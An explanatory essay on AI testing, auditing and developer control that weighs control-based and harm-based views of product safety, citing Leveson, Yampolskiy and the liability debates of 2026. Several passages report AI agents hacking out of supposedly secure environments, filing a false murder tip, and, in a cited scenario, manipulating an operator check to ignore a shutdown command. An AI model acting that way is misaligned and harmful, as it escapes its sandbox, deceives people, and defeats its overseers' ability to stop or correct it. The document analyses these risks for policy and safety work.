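# Why AI systems are hard to fully test and audit, and whether a product its developer cannot control is unsafe

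## What it means to test, audit and control an AI product

An AI product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, is software that gets most of its behaviour from a model, which is a large network of numbers adjusted through training to turn inputs into useful outputs. Companies test these products before releasing them, but no set of tests covers everything a product may do, and developers have reported their own systems acting against their intentions. Some engineers, lawyers and policy researchers would call a product unsafe simply because its developer cannot control it, while others would first ask how much harm it does. In this debate, the words "test", "audit", "hazard" and "control" have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

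### How a language model produces an output

Most current AI products run on large language models, which write text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, based on all the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a separate routine, the decoder, picks one token. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process. In sampling, the decoder picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities.

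The formula, known as the softmax, gives token $i$ with score $z_i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the arithmetic for a customer-support agent with a refund dispute in front of it. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as browsing, running code or filling in forms.) To keep the example small, they treat each possible action as a single token:

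| Next action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

This example uses invented scores but the real mechanism. At a temperature of 1, the agent denies the request outright about once in fifty runs, and two runs on the same message begin with different actions slightly more than half the time. Such a system is called non-deterministic because it can give different outputs for the same input.

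A developer can turn off the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the decoder always take the most probable token, but the same input still often gives different outputs. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues asked one model 1,000 times at temperature zero to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This happened because a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Rounding then makes the totals differ very slightly, which can change which token is most probable when two are almost equal. When the researchers kept the order of the additions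 the same, all 1,000 answers were identical. Doing so slowed the model down. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 with the better of their two repeatable versions.

Developers can remove non-determinism from a model, though doing so has drawbacks. Removing it would make tests easier to reproduce. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the processors, can change a model's answers and therefore its measured accuracy. But repeatable behaviour can still be bad. Nancy Leveson notes in *Safety-III* (2026) that a hospital can perform an unsafe procedure in exactly the same way on every patient. Similarly, a deterministic support agent that wrongly denies one customer's refund will deny it every time, and the developer still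 does not know how it will treat a customer who words the complaint differently.

Small differences also grow in an agent. Its software treats the model's text as an action, carries the action out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. One changed token can change a database query, and the different records it returns can alter every later step. Databases and web pages also change between runs, and Hydari and Iqbal stress that no decoder setting can prevent that.

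### Learned behaviour, and the product around the model

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions, so if a program refuses a refund, they can usually find the line responsible. A language model has no such line because developers train it instead of writing out its instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes two stages of training. Developers first expose a network to billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of its connections. They then train it further, partly by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they do not, and alternate this with tests until the results meet their specifications. Developers choose the examples, rewards and tests, but they do not set the weights one by one, and researchers still understand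 poorly how the weights produce a particular answer.

Customers rarely use a model on its own. They use a product, which is one or more models together with instructions, tools, permissions, filters and monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a product that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Each part affects what the product does, and a developer can change most of them far faster than it can retrain a model. For example, an AI support agent without permission to issue refunds cannot issue a wrong one, whatever text its model produces. A test result for a model may therefore not hold for a product built on it. Other companies also build products on the same model, with tools and instructions that the model's developer may never have tried.

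### Components with a pass mark, and assistants without one

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) uses the thermostat as the extreme case of a simple controller. It needs to track only the current temperature and the set point, plus perhaps a few rules about how the temperature changes. An engineer can write its specification in two lines: heat on when the room is below the set point, heat off when the room reaches it. A tester can check the thermostat against that specification across the whole range of temperatures in an afternoon. TechRadar's *Testing AI is not like testing software*, a column by the founder of a software-testing company, gives the similar example of a login button, which either works or doesn't, and if it fails, it fails again when somebody repeats the steps.

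Nobody can do this for a general assistant, for two reasons. One is the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$, sequences of 20 tokens. Hydari and Iqbal give that figure for outputs, but the same calculation applies to users' requests, many of which are much longer. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to list.

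The other reason is that nobody can list all the correct outputs either. "Queens" and "New York City" are both correct answers to where Feynman was born, so a tester who had stored one of the 80 answers as the right one would have failed many good ones. Somebody has to write a scoring rule or judge the answers, and reasonable judges will differ over what counts as a good summary or a fair refusal.

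Large conventional programs, like AI products, have more possible inputs than anyone can try. Even fairly simple computer control can be involved in an accident caused by the way components interact, as in the chemical reactor case that *Engineering a Safer World* describes. But Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) observe in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that traditional hazard analysis has worked best where engineers could trace failures to a broken part, where behaviour was mostly deterministic, and where people had programmed the system's objectives explicitly. An AI product may meet none of those conditions.

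### Testing and auditing

A test, or evaluation, runs a system on chosen inputs and scores the results. An audit is an independent examination of a system, and often of its developer, against stated claims or standards. An auditor may run tests, but also reads records, interviews staff and checks whether the company's claims are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. For the most capable systems, the paper proposes that outside auditors do both, with deep access to information that the company does not publish.

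A test of the refund agent might find that it denied 19 of 1,000 valid requests. An auditor would ask whether the company ran that test on the version it sells, who saw the result, whether 19 exceeded the company's own limit, and what happened next.

Examiners' access to a system varies greatly. With black-box access they can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity. Their independence also varies. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes internal audits, which a company's own team carries out, from external audits by outside firms, researchers or officially appointed bodies. Internal audits help developers improve a system, but companies rarely publish the results and outsiders tend not to find them credible. They would hardly count as audits under the stricter definition used here.

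### Hazard and harm

Harm is a loss, such as an injury, a death, stolen money or a ruined reputation. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not it does. *Engineering a Safer World* illustrates this with air traffic control, where the hazard is two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation. Even if the aircraft miss each other, the controllers have let the system into a state it should never be in. They can influence separation, but can do little about the weather or the pilots' eyesight.

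Two features of this definition matter for AI. A hazard does not require that anything has broken, so, as Barrett and colleagues point out, a model can contribute to one while operating just as its training shaped it. The definition also leaves out states that a system must be in to do its job. An aircraft in the air could crash, but being in the air is not a hazard, because an air transport system cannot work if its aircraft stay on the ground. Much of the dispute is arguably about whether an AI product's unpredictability is more like being in the air or more like flying too close. An assistant that can write text nobody foresaw is unpredictable whenever it runs, which makes it seem more like being in the air. One might answer that giving such an assistant access to a bank account is avoidable, as flying too close is.

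Writers on AI also disagree about whether loss of control is itself a harm. Barrett and colleagues report a minority view that it is a psychological harm and a more common view that it is a hazardous state that may lead to harm. Definitions of safety differ too. Leveson defines it as freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable, and notes that some fields and countries define it as an acceptable risk of a specific loss. She also warns that when no losses occur, people come to believe the risk has fallen, though it may not have changed.

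### What counts as control

From here on, developer control means four abilities: to set what a product does, to predict what it will do, to detect when it does something else, and to stop and correct it. This working definition comes from no statute or standard, but it resembles existing accounts of control. *Engineering a Safer World* lists four requirements for any controller, human or automatic: a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett and colleagues quote, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That covers setting, stopping and correcting but leaves out prediction and detection, and a developer who can stop a product still needs to know when to do so.

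A developer can have some of these abilities without the others. Suppose a company trains a model and publishes the weights for anyone to download. The company set the model's behaviour through training, and its tests let it predict fairly well how the unaltered model will answer common requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such a model, and that users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is monitoring. Because other people run copies on their own machines, the company cannot reliably detect when a copy starts helping with fraud, and cannot stop that copy if it finds out. If the company had kept the weights and offered the model only through its own website, it could have watched for misuse and withdrawn the model the same day, though it would have been no better at predicting the model's answers.

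Each ability is also a matter of degree, and the degree varies by behaviour. The maker of the refund agent may be nearly certain that it will reply in French to a customer who writes in French, but have only a rough idea how often it will reject a valid claim.

### Three views and what divides them

On one view, a product that its developer cannot control is unsafe for that reason alone, even if it has hurt nobody. On a second, safety depends only on the harm a product does, so a developer's lack of control matters only to the extent that it adds to that harm. On a third, auditors must examine the developer's whole process as well as the product. Brundage and colleagues argue for such audits, partly because a model can do damage inside a company that never releases it.

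People who hold these views disagree on a few questions, most of them at least partly empirical. One is how much a finite number of tests can show about a product with more possible inputs than anyone can try. Another is whether a model's behaviour in tests carries over to use, especially when the model can distinguish the two. They also disagree about how much of each of the four abilities developers have today. A legal question is whether lack of control is a defect, meaning a shortfall in safety that makes a producer liable for the harm it causes. If control does matter, the remaining questions are what evidence would show that a developer has enough of it, and whether the developer could present that evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

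## The view that a product its developer cannot control is unsafe

People who call an uncontrolled AI product unsafe do not need to show that it has hurt anybody. In its strongest form, their argument runs as follows:

1. A product is unsafe if it can get into states that lead to serious harm, and nobody can reliably keep it out of them or get it out again in time.
2. Keeping a product out of such states takes all four abilities that make up control (setting, predicting, detecting, and stopping and correcting).
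3. Some AI products can do serious harm, above all agents that can use the internet, run code or spend money.
4. The developers of those products lack at least one of the four abilities where it matters, and no customer, regulator or barrier makes up for the gap.
5. Those products are therefore unsafe, including the ones that have not hurt anybody yet.

The short version, that a product is unsafe if its developer cannot control it, leaves out premise 3 and the second half of premise 4. Without them, the argument would count even a program that can do nothing worse than write a bad limerick as unsafe, because its developer cannot control what it will rhyme.

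Whether developers lack these abilities is a factual matter. People who judge products by their harm would reject the first premise, because they want to know how often the harm happens and how bad it is. The best reason to accept the premise is that a record of harm describes only the past. A company that controls its product has some reason to expect a clean record to continue when customers use the product in new ways, while a company without control may just have been lucky.

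### Defective brakes and small failures

In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (October 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called on the US government to temporarily recall such agents until companies could fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes". The New York Times had just reported an incident involving Anthropic's agents. Marcus already thought OpenAI was handling its own incidents badly, and seeing the same thing at a second company convinced him that nobody could trust the current generation of agents. He also quoted David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI. Robinson said that a loss of control could do far more harm than a nuclear meltdown, and that the industry's internal safeguards are nowhere near what people expect of a nuclear plant. Robinson describes himself as a writer, not a scientist, so his evidence is about how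 OpenAI runs its safety work, not about the models.

In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), Marcus writes that what matters is whether people can control the models and whether companies let them roam the internet, not how powerful the models are. His objection is therefore to lack of control combined with reach, as in premises 3 and 4, and his recall would not cover a chatbot that only answers questions. When Axios reported tens of thousands of incidents involving agents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm, Marcus still complained in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026) that the government had not ordered a recall.

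The comparison with brakes is useful because a car with bad brakes is dangerous before it crashes. But a carmaker knows what working brakes do and can fit new ones, whereas nobody has an equivalent part for an agent, so a "temporary" recall might have no end date. Marcus gave part of an answer in an interview for PBS's *artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*. He wanted industry standards that change over time and include monitoring agents and making sure that sandboxes work. (A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from the wider internet.) A regulator could check for those things and lift the recall once it found them.

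A recall would also not have prevented some of the best-known incidents. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Taking products off the market does not stop a company from running agents in-house. The incidents are still evidence against the safety of products built on similar models, but only indirect evidence.

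Jason Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, concludes from the companies' own reports that OpenAI and Anthropic lost control of their agents or never had it, and he objects to their leaders describing this as a future danger. In his view, decades of talk about human extinction have distracted regulators and engineers from smaller problems that they could have solved, such as deception, loss of privacy and people's excessive trust in automation. He expects those problems to contribute to larger disasters, because catastrophes tend to be system failures in which small faults "combine or cascade".

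Accident research supports that last point. Barrett and colleagues cite Leveson's finding that control systems often degrade over time, so several weaknesses build up before an event exposes them together. But Millar gives no evidence that the harms on his list share causes with the large failures he fears. Making a chatbot less likely to encourage emotional dependence would not obviously have kept an agent inside its sandbox. "Never in control" is also too strong if it covers all four abilities. A company whose agent escapes has failed to predict or contain it, but may still be able to shut it down once someone notices.

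### Accidents as failures of control

The engineering basis for the view comes from Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, which treats safety as a control problem and accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints, or limits on what a system may do. Engineers derive these constraints from hazards. For example, an automated train's door could close while a passenger is standing in the doorway, so the system must detect anything in the door's path and reverse the door.

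Leveson applies this to the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft had to hit the surface with no more than a certain force, but its software mistook sensor noise for a sign that it had landed, and so did not control the speed of descent. She also applies it to organisations. In the *Challenger* disaster, rubber seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas, but she also asks why managers launched the shuttle when engineers had raised concerns about the seals in cold weather. People had known long before the accident that the second O-ring did not provide a real backup, but that information never reached the relevant NASA database, and the people who decided to launch did not know it.

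Teaching slides on MIT OpenCourseWare show the basic unit of her theory, a loop between a controller and the process it controls. Suppose that the refund agent can now pay refunds itself, and that it must never pay anybody except the customer who placed the order. The loop then works like this:

1. The controller, here the company's operations team, starts from that constraint.
2. The team consults its process model, meaning its picture of how the agent behaves. From testing, the team believes that the agent always checks who is asking.
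3. The team chooses a control action. It might rewrite the agent's instructions, lower the refund limit, take away the permission to pay, or shut the agent down.
4. An actuator carries out the action. In an AI product this is usually software that installs the new instructions or cuts off access.
5. The agent, which is the controlled process, goes on handling claims under the new conditions.
6. Sensors, such as payment logs, alerts and customer complaints, send back feedback. The team updates its picture of the agent and goes round again.

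The slides list four ways for a control action to be unsafe. The team might not act at all when fraudsters find a wording that works. It might make matters worse, for example by adding an instruction that confuses the agent. It might act too late, or restore the permission to pay before finding the cause. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a longer checklist, which also includes acting in the wrong order, and applies it to a product built on language models. The control actions it examines include data scientists modifying the models themselves, since a repair can also introduce a hazard.

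AI makes several parts of this loop harder. According to the same slides, accidents often happen because the controller's picture of the process is wrong, and Barrett and colleagues describe how this can happen with a trained model. Tests may fail to distinguish the goal the developer intended from a similar one the model learned. For example, the refund agent might have learned to pay anybody who quotes a valid order number. If every tester quoted their own number, the tests would miss this error, and it would appear only when somebody used a number copied from discarded packaging.

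A team can also underestimate a model's capabilities and give it safeguards designed for a weaker one. To prevent this, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A company can meet this constraint only if it knows what those capabilities are.

Speed is another difficulty. Barrett and colleagues note that when an agent acts faster than people can respond, people have to act on predictions instead of feedback, and their predictions may be poor. A company may also come to depend so heavily on its agent that nobody is willing to switch it off.

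Leveson's theory only partly supports the view, because the control need not come from the developer, or from any person. *Engineering a Safer World* describes old railway signals with weighted arms. If the cable broke, gravity dropped the arm to "stop". Leveson calls such devices passive controls, because they keep people safe just by being there, and she also counts management, regulation and culture as controls. If the company's bank refused to send a refund to any account except the one that paid for the order, the constraint would hold whatever the agent did. A sandbox is supposed to work similarly, but unlike gravity, it is software that an agent good at hacking can attack.

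The theory also provides little guidance on how much control is enough. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find some control that was inadequate. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a product has to set the standard in advance, and to do that she needs more than the idea that accidents come from inadequate control.

### Yampolskiy's stronger claim

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, even in principle. If he is right, a recall could never completely fix a sufficiently advanced AI product.

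Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy argues that none of the four can guarantee both safety and control.

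He argues against explicit control with a paradox in which an AI is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. This shows that no system can follow every possible order. But no soldier could follow that order either, and armies still function. Safety never depends on anyone giving that order, and an order such as "stop" involves no contradiction.

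He argues against delegated control on the grounds that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since one with the same values would not be very useful. That seems wrong, because a doctor who wants exactly what her patient wants, and knows more medicine, is very useful. For the two kinds of control in between, he argues that people can only trade control against safety, and illustrates this with curves that he does not derive from any data.

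Yampolskiy also borrows results from control theory. One, from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, is that a regulator that works by correcting errors can never be perfect, because it would then have no errors to respond to. But an imperfect regulator can still work well enough. A thermostat has to let the room cool slightly before it turns on the heat, and the room stays comfortable anyway.

Conant and Ashby showed that the best simple regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence, because they cannot model one. But a bank can cap an AI agent's payments without understanding how the agent reasons. This reply works better for today's agents than for a superintelligence, which might find a way round the cap that nobody at the bank had thought of.

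Yampolskiy deliberately limits his analysis to the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he asks for 100% certainty. He grants that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe. He also allows that a system with some capability given up in return for some control could be very useful and "present only a limited degree of risk", which is about what people expect of a car. But he argues that partial safety is not good enough when human extinction is at stake.

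He also quotes people who doubt that the problem is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, points out that calling it impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, which one counterexample would refute. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano says the lack of a solution so far is weak evidence that none exists.

Yampolskiy does establish that developers were assuming a superintelligence could be controlled. He could find no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that it could, and it is reasonable to want one before building such a system. Barrett and colleagues similarly say that modelling a system's controls can be worthwhile even if the designers learn only that they should not build the system. Neither point settles whether a particular company has enough control over a particular agent in 2026.

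### Which of the four abilities a product can do without

Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about safety management in nuclear power, give four conditions for successful control that closely match Leveson's requirements for a controller. They call all four necessary, which supports premise 2. But people accept many products for which these conditions are far from fully met, and they accept gaps in some conditions more readily than in others.

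Many products are partly unpredictable. A drug company cannot say which patient will get a rash, and a slot machine would be useless if its owner could predict the results. But these businesses know the range of outcomes and roughly how often each occurs. By the same standard, it matters little that two runs of the refund agent begin with different actions, but not knowing whether the agent might one day send all the company's money to a stranger would be a problem.

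Many products have effects that their developers did not choose. Aspirin can irritate the stomach, for example, and doctors manage the problem by limiting doses and warning certain patients. Similarly, an AI developer that cannot determine every answer can still limit what the product has permission to do.

The faster a product can do damage, the sooner its developer needs to detect it. *Engineering a Safer World* analyses the case of Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004, after five years on sale, because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes. An AI agent can take thousands of actions overnight, so its faults may need to be detected much sooner.

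People accept few products that nobody can stop once they are in use, and most of those stop by themselves. For example, a swallowed pill wears off, and a lit firework burns out. An AI agent, by contrast, can keep going for as long as it has a computer to run on, and if it can start copies of itself, switching off one machine may not be enough. So being unable to stop a product is much stronger evidence that it is unsafe than being unable to predict its every output.

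Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Frazier (2026) points out in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when. The switch could also fail. Barrett and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent with its own goals manipulates the check on who is giving orders, treats its real operator as an impostor and ignores the command.

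A product can be safe to use even if only someone other than its developer can stop it. A driver can stop a car after the carmaker has sold it and can no longer do so, and defective brakes are dangerous because they take that ability away from the driver. Similarly, people who download a model's published weights can switch off their own copies even though the developer cannot, but this helps only if they want to prevent those copies from causing harm.

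### Dogs, drugs and employees

Nobody has complete control over a complicated product, so a safety standard has to specify how much control is enough. Otherwise, "uncontrolled" could describe every product or none. Brakes also vary in how well they work, and regulators deal with that by setting a maximum stopping distance. The constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* suggests the general form of a standard for AI, in which the control required rises with the model's capability and autonomy. It does not include a number, and without one, companies and regulators can agree on the principle but still disagree about whether any given product meets it.

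A related objection is that people live happily with things they only partly control. Dogs sometimes bite, drugs have side effects, and employees steal, make mistakes and ignore instructions. Barrett and colleagues take the comparison with employees seriously, noting that people and AI systems are both "grown", both rely on large and somewhat inscrutable neural networks, and can both deceive. A chief executive is also less capable than the company's thousands of employees combined, but controls them through layers of management.

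Defenders of the view can reply that people tolerate imperfect control in these cases because something else makes up for it. They tolerate it in dogs mainly because a dog can bite only whoever is nearby, and a lead or a fence limits its reach further. Nobody controls what a tiger wants to do, so zoos rely on the enclosure. But an AI agent with internet access can reach millions of people, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that the measures meant to contain it may fail.

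Drugs have known failure rates because trials measure how often side effects occur. Those rates stay useful because each pill is chemically the same, but an AI agent's failure rate can change whenever its developer updates the model or a customer connects a new tool. Marcus wants independent scientific panels to review AI the way the US Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs, but a panel would have to decide how long its findings remained valid.

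Companies can trust employees they don't fully control partly because someone is answerable for what happens. An employee who steals knows she can lose her job or go to prison. An AI agent has no job to lose, so a company or a person has to answer for what it does. Barrett and colleagues add that AI may differ from people in its speed, in how hard it pursues a goal and in how widely it can deceive. A fault in a model is also present in every copy of it, whereas one employee's dishonesty doesn't spread to the rest of the staff automatically.

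These replies hold for today's most open-ended agents, but they do not show that AI products differ in kind from other products. A company can limit what an agent can do by restricting its permissions, measure how often a fixed version of it fails, and accept liability for what it does. If a company did all of this, its agent would be in much the same position as a guard dog behind a good fence.

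### The most defensible version

The view is therefore most convincing in a narrower form: an AI product is unsafe if it could do serious harm with the access it has, no separate barrier would keep that harm small, and nobody can show that they would notice the product going wrong and stop it in time. Under this version, a product can be unsafe even if it has never hurt anybody.

This version does not require developers to predict every output, and it counts control by customers and other people as well as by the developer. It also makes safety depend on access. The same model could be unsafe in a product that sends payments by itself but acceptable in one that prepares payments for a person to approve, if the person really checks them. A company facing Marcus's recall could then satisfy a regulator by removing some of the agent's permissions instead of withdrawing it.

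The most contentious words are "nobody can show", because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to sell the product. The argument for this is that the company has the logs, the test results and the model itself, while outsiders usually have none of them. The drawback is that regulators would keep some harmless agents off the market, and people would lose whatever good those agents might have done.

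## The view that a product is unsafe only if it does too much harm

People who judge products by their results consider a product unsafe only if it does more harm than its benefits justify. When deciding whether to ban an AI agent, they weigh the good it would do against the injuries and thefts that a ban might prevent. To them, the developer's lack of control matters only as evidence of how much harm to expect.

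### Good records and poor understanding

General anaesthesia became very safe even though doctors used it for well over a century without an agreed explanation of how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Cigarette makers understand their product well and closely control its contents, but smoking kills a large share of lifelong smokers. Judging the two products by how well people understood them would wrongly rank cigarettes as safer.

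Anaesthetics are a better argument against requiring people to understand a product than against requiring them to control it. An anaesthetist stays beside the patient, watches the monitors and can turn off the gas, so she can detect trouble and stop it even if she cannot explain how the drug works.

The alternatives to a product also matter. If self-driving cars killed half as many people per mile as human drivers do, banning them because engineers could not predict every manoeuvre would lead to more deaths. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, the law professor Gabriel Weil said he wanted society to get the benefits of AI even while it remains imperfect. Some of those benefits may come from behaviour that nobody predicted. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat a human champion at the board game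 Go partly because it did not play as people do.

"Too much harm" has to mean too much expected harm, since a product's clean record may only be luck. Expected harm is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 million counts as $10,000. Somebody has to estimate those probabilities, and one option is to leave that to the developer and make it pay for the harm if its estimates are wrong.

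### How liability sets the level of care

Economists have shown that, under ideal conditions, a company that must pay for the harm it does will keep adding precautions until one more would cost as much as the harm it prevents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this stopping point the efficient level of care.

Suppose that the refund agent sometimes pays a customer's refund to a thief, and that each wrong payment costs the customer $1,000. With invented figures, the company's choices for a year might look like this:

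| Care taken | Cost of care | Wrong payments | Harm to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 500 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Testing | $50,000 | 200 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Testing and monitoring | $120,000 | 80 | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| Testing, monitoring and a person approving every payment | $400,000 | 10 | $10,000 | $410,000 |

If customers could not claim their money back, the cheapest choice for the company would be to do nothing. If it has to repay all of them, it pays the amount in the last column, so it will test and monitor. Monitoring costs an extra $70,000 and prevents $120,000 of harm, whereas paying people to approve every refund would cost a further $280,000 and prevent only $70,000. With testing and monitoring, eighty payments a year still go wrong. People who judge by results would call the agent safe enough if its benefits are worth more than $200,000,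 even though nobody can predict which payment will go wrong next.

If a level of care $x$ costs $C(x)$ and leaves an expected harm of $H(x)$, the company picks the $x$ that minimizes $C(x) + H(x)$. Where care varies smoothly, $C'(x) = -H'(x)$ at that level, so the last dollar spent on care prevents a dollar of expected harm.

A company that has to repay everyone its product harms is under strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence or intent. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if it had taken too little care. A court that knew everything in the table could use either rule to get the company to monitor. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 1932 case in which an American court held tugboat owners responsible for barges that sank in a storm, because a cheap radio would have brought them the weather warnings. Judges could find out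 what a radio cost and did, but they would find it much harder to work out which precautions an AI company should have taken. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that victims, too, would struggle under a negligence rule, because they must prove a mistake that the system's complexity may hide. Under strict liability, the court has to establish only that the product caused the harm and how much, while the company, which knows most about the agent, works out which precautions are worth taking.

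The rules also affect whether the company uses the agent at all. Suppose the agent earns it $150,000 a year. Under a negligence rule, the company spends $120,000 on testing and monitoring, leaves its customers to bear the other $80,000, and keeps the agent. Under strict liability, it would switch the agent off, which is the right result if nobody else benefits. But if customers gained another $100,000 from faster refunds and the company could not charge them for it, the agent would be worth more than it cost, yet the company would still switch it off under strict liability. Ramakrishnan considers such benefits to people other than the developer when comparing the two rules for general-purpose models.

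### Sacks on approval and liability

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and asked the US government for an antitrust exemption to let them discuss how. David Sacks replied on X that they could slow down without the exemption. Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes Sacks's main demand: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability."

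Sacks then told Bloomberg that companies have a basic obligation to make their products safe and should not ask for exemptions in return for meeting it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) that he also agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had said that AI companies could face civil and even criminal cases over unsafe products. Khan wants the government to enforce existing laws, as Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) describes, and she and Sacks agree on little else about the industry.

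Sacks has a good point about the word "supersedes". Some policy proposals would give companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for outside audits and disclosures. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this approach the "carrot". If approval gave developers the same immunity, people harmed by an approved product might have nobody to sue, and its developer would have less reason to look for dangers the regulator had missed.

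But that is a reason not to let approval replace liability, and a country can have both. Marcus argues this in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), using aviation as the example. He had told a Senate hearing in 2023 that lawsuits can take a decade or more. Senator Josh Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful, and that regulators usually end up serving the companies they are supposed to watch. Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

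Sacks also objects to approval on practical grounds. In August he warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the state offices that license American drivers, would create long queues of models waiting for tests and handicap the United States against China. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that most people are glad somebody inspects cars. These examples are a better reply to the claim that regulation kills competition than to the worry about queues. Delays in inspecting restaurants matter little to the national economy, whereas a few months is a long time for an AI model.

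Sacks does not think liability alone is enough, either. He told Bloomberg that standards for transparency and auditing would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies.

### The case for strict liability, and its drawbacks

Interest in strict liability grew after a series of incidents with AI agents. Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (October 2026) describes how one of Anthropic's agents tried to fill in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn compares strict liability to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner has to pay if it hurts someone, whatever precautions the owner took. Two weeks earlier, senators from both parties had pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI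 Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

The legal argument is that some activities stay dangerous however carefully people do them. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, puts advanced AI among them because some of its risk to computer systems cannot be removed. Desai, in *'Strict liability'*, compares it to explosives. Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that courts should treat creating powerful systems "that we do not understand" as abnormally dangerous. He treats this lack of understanding as a reason to make developers pay for harm, whereas Marcus would recall the product.

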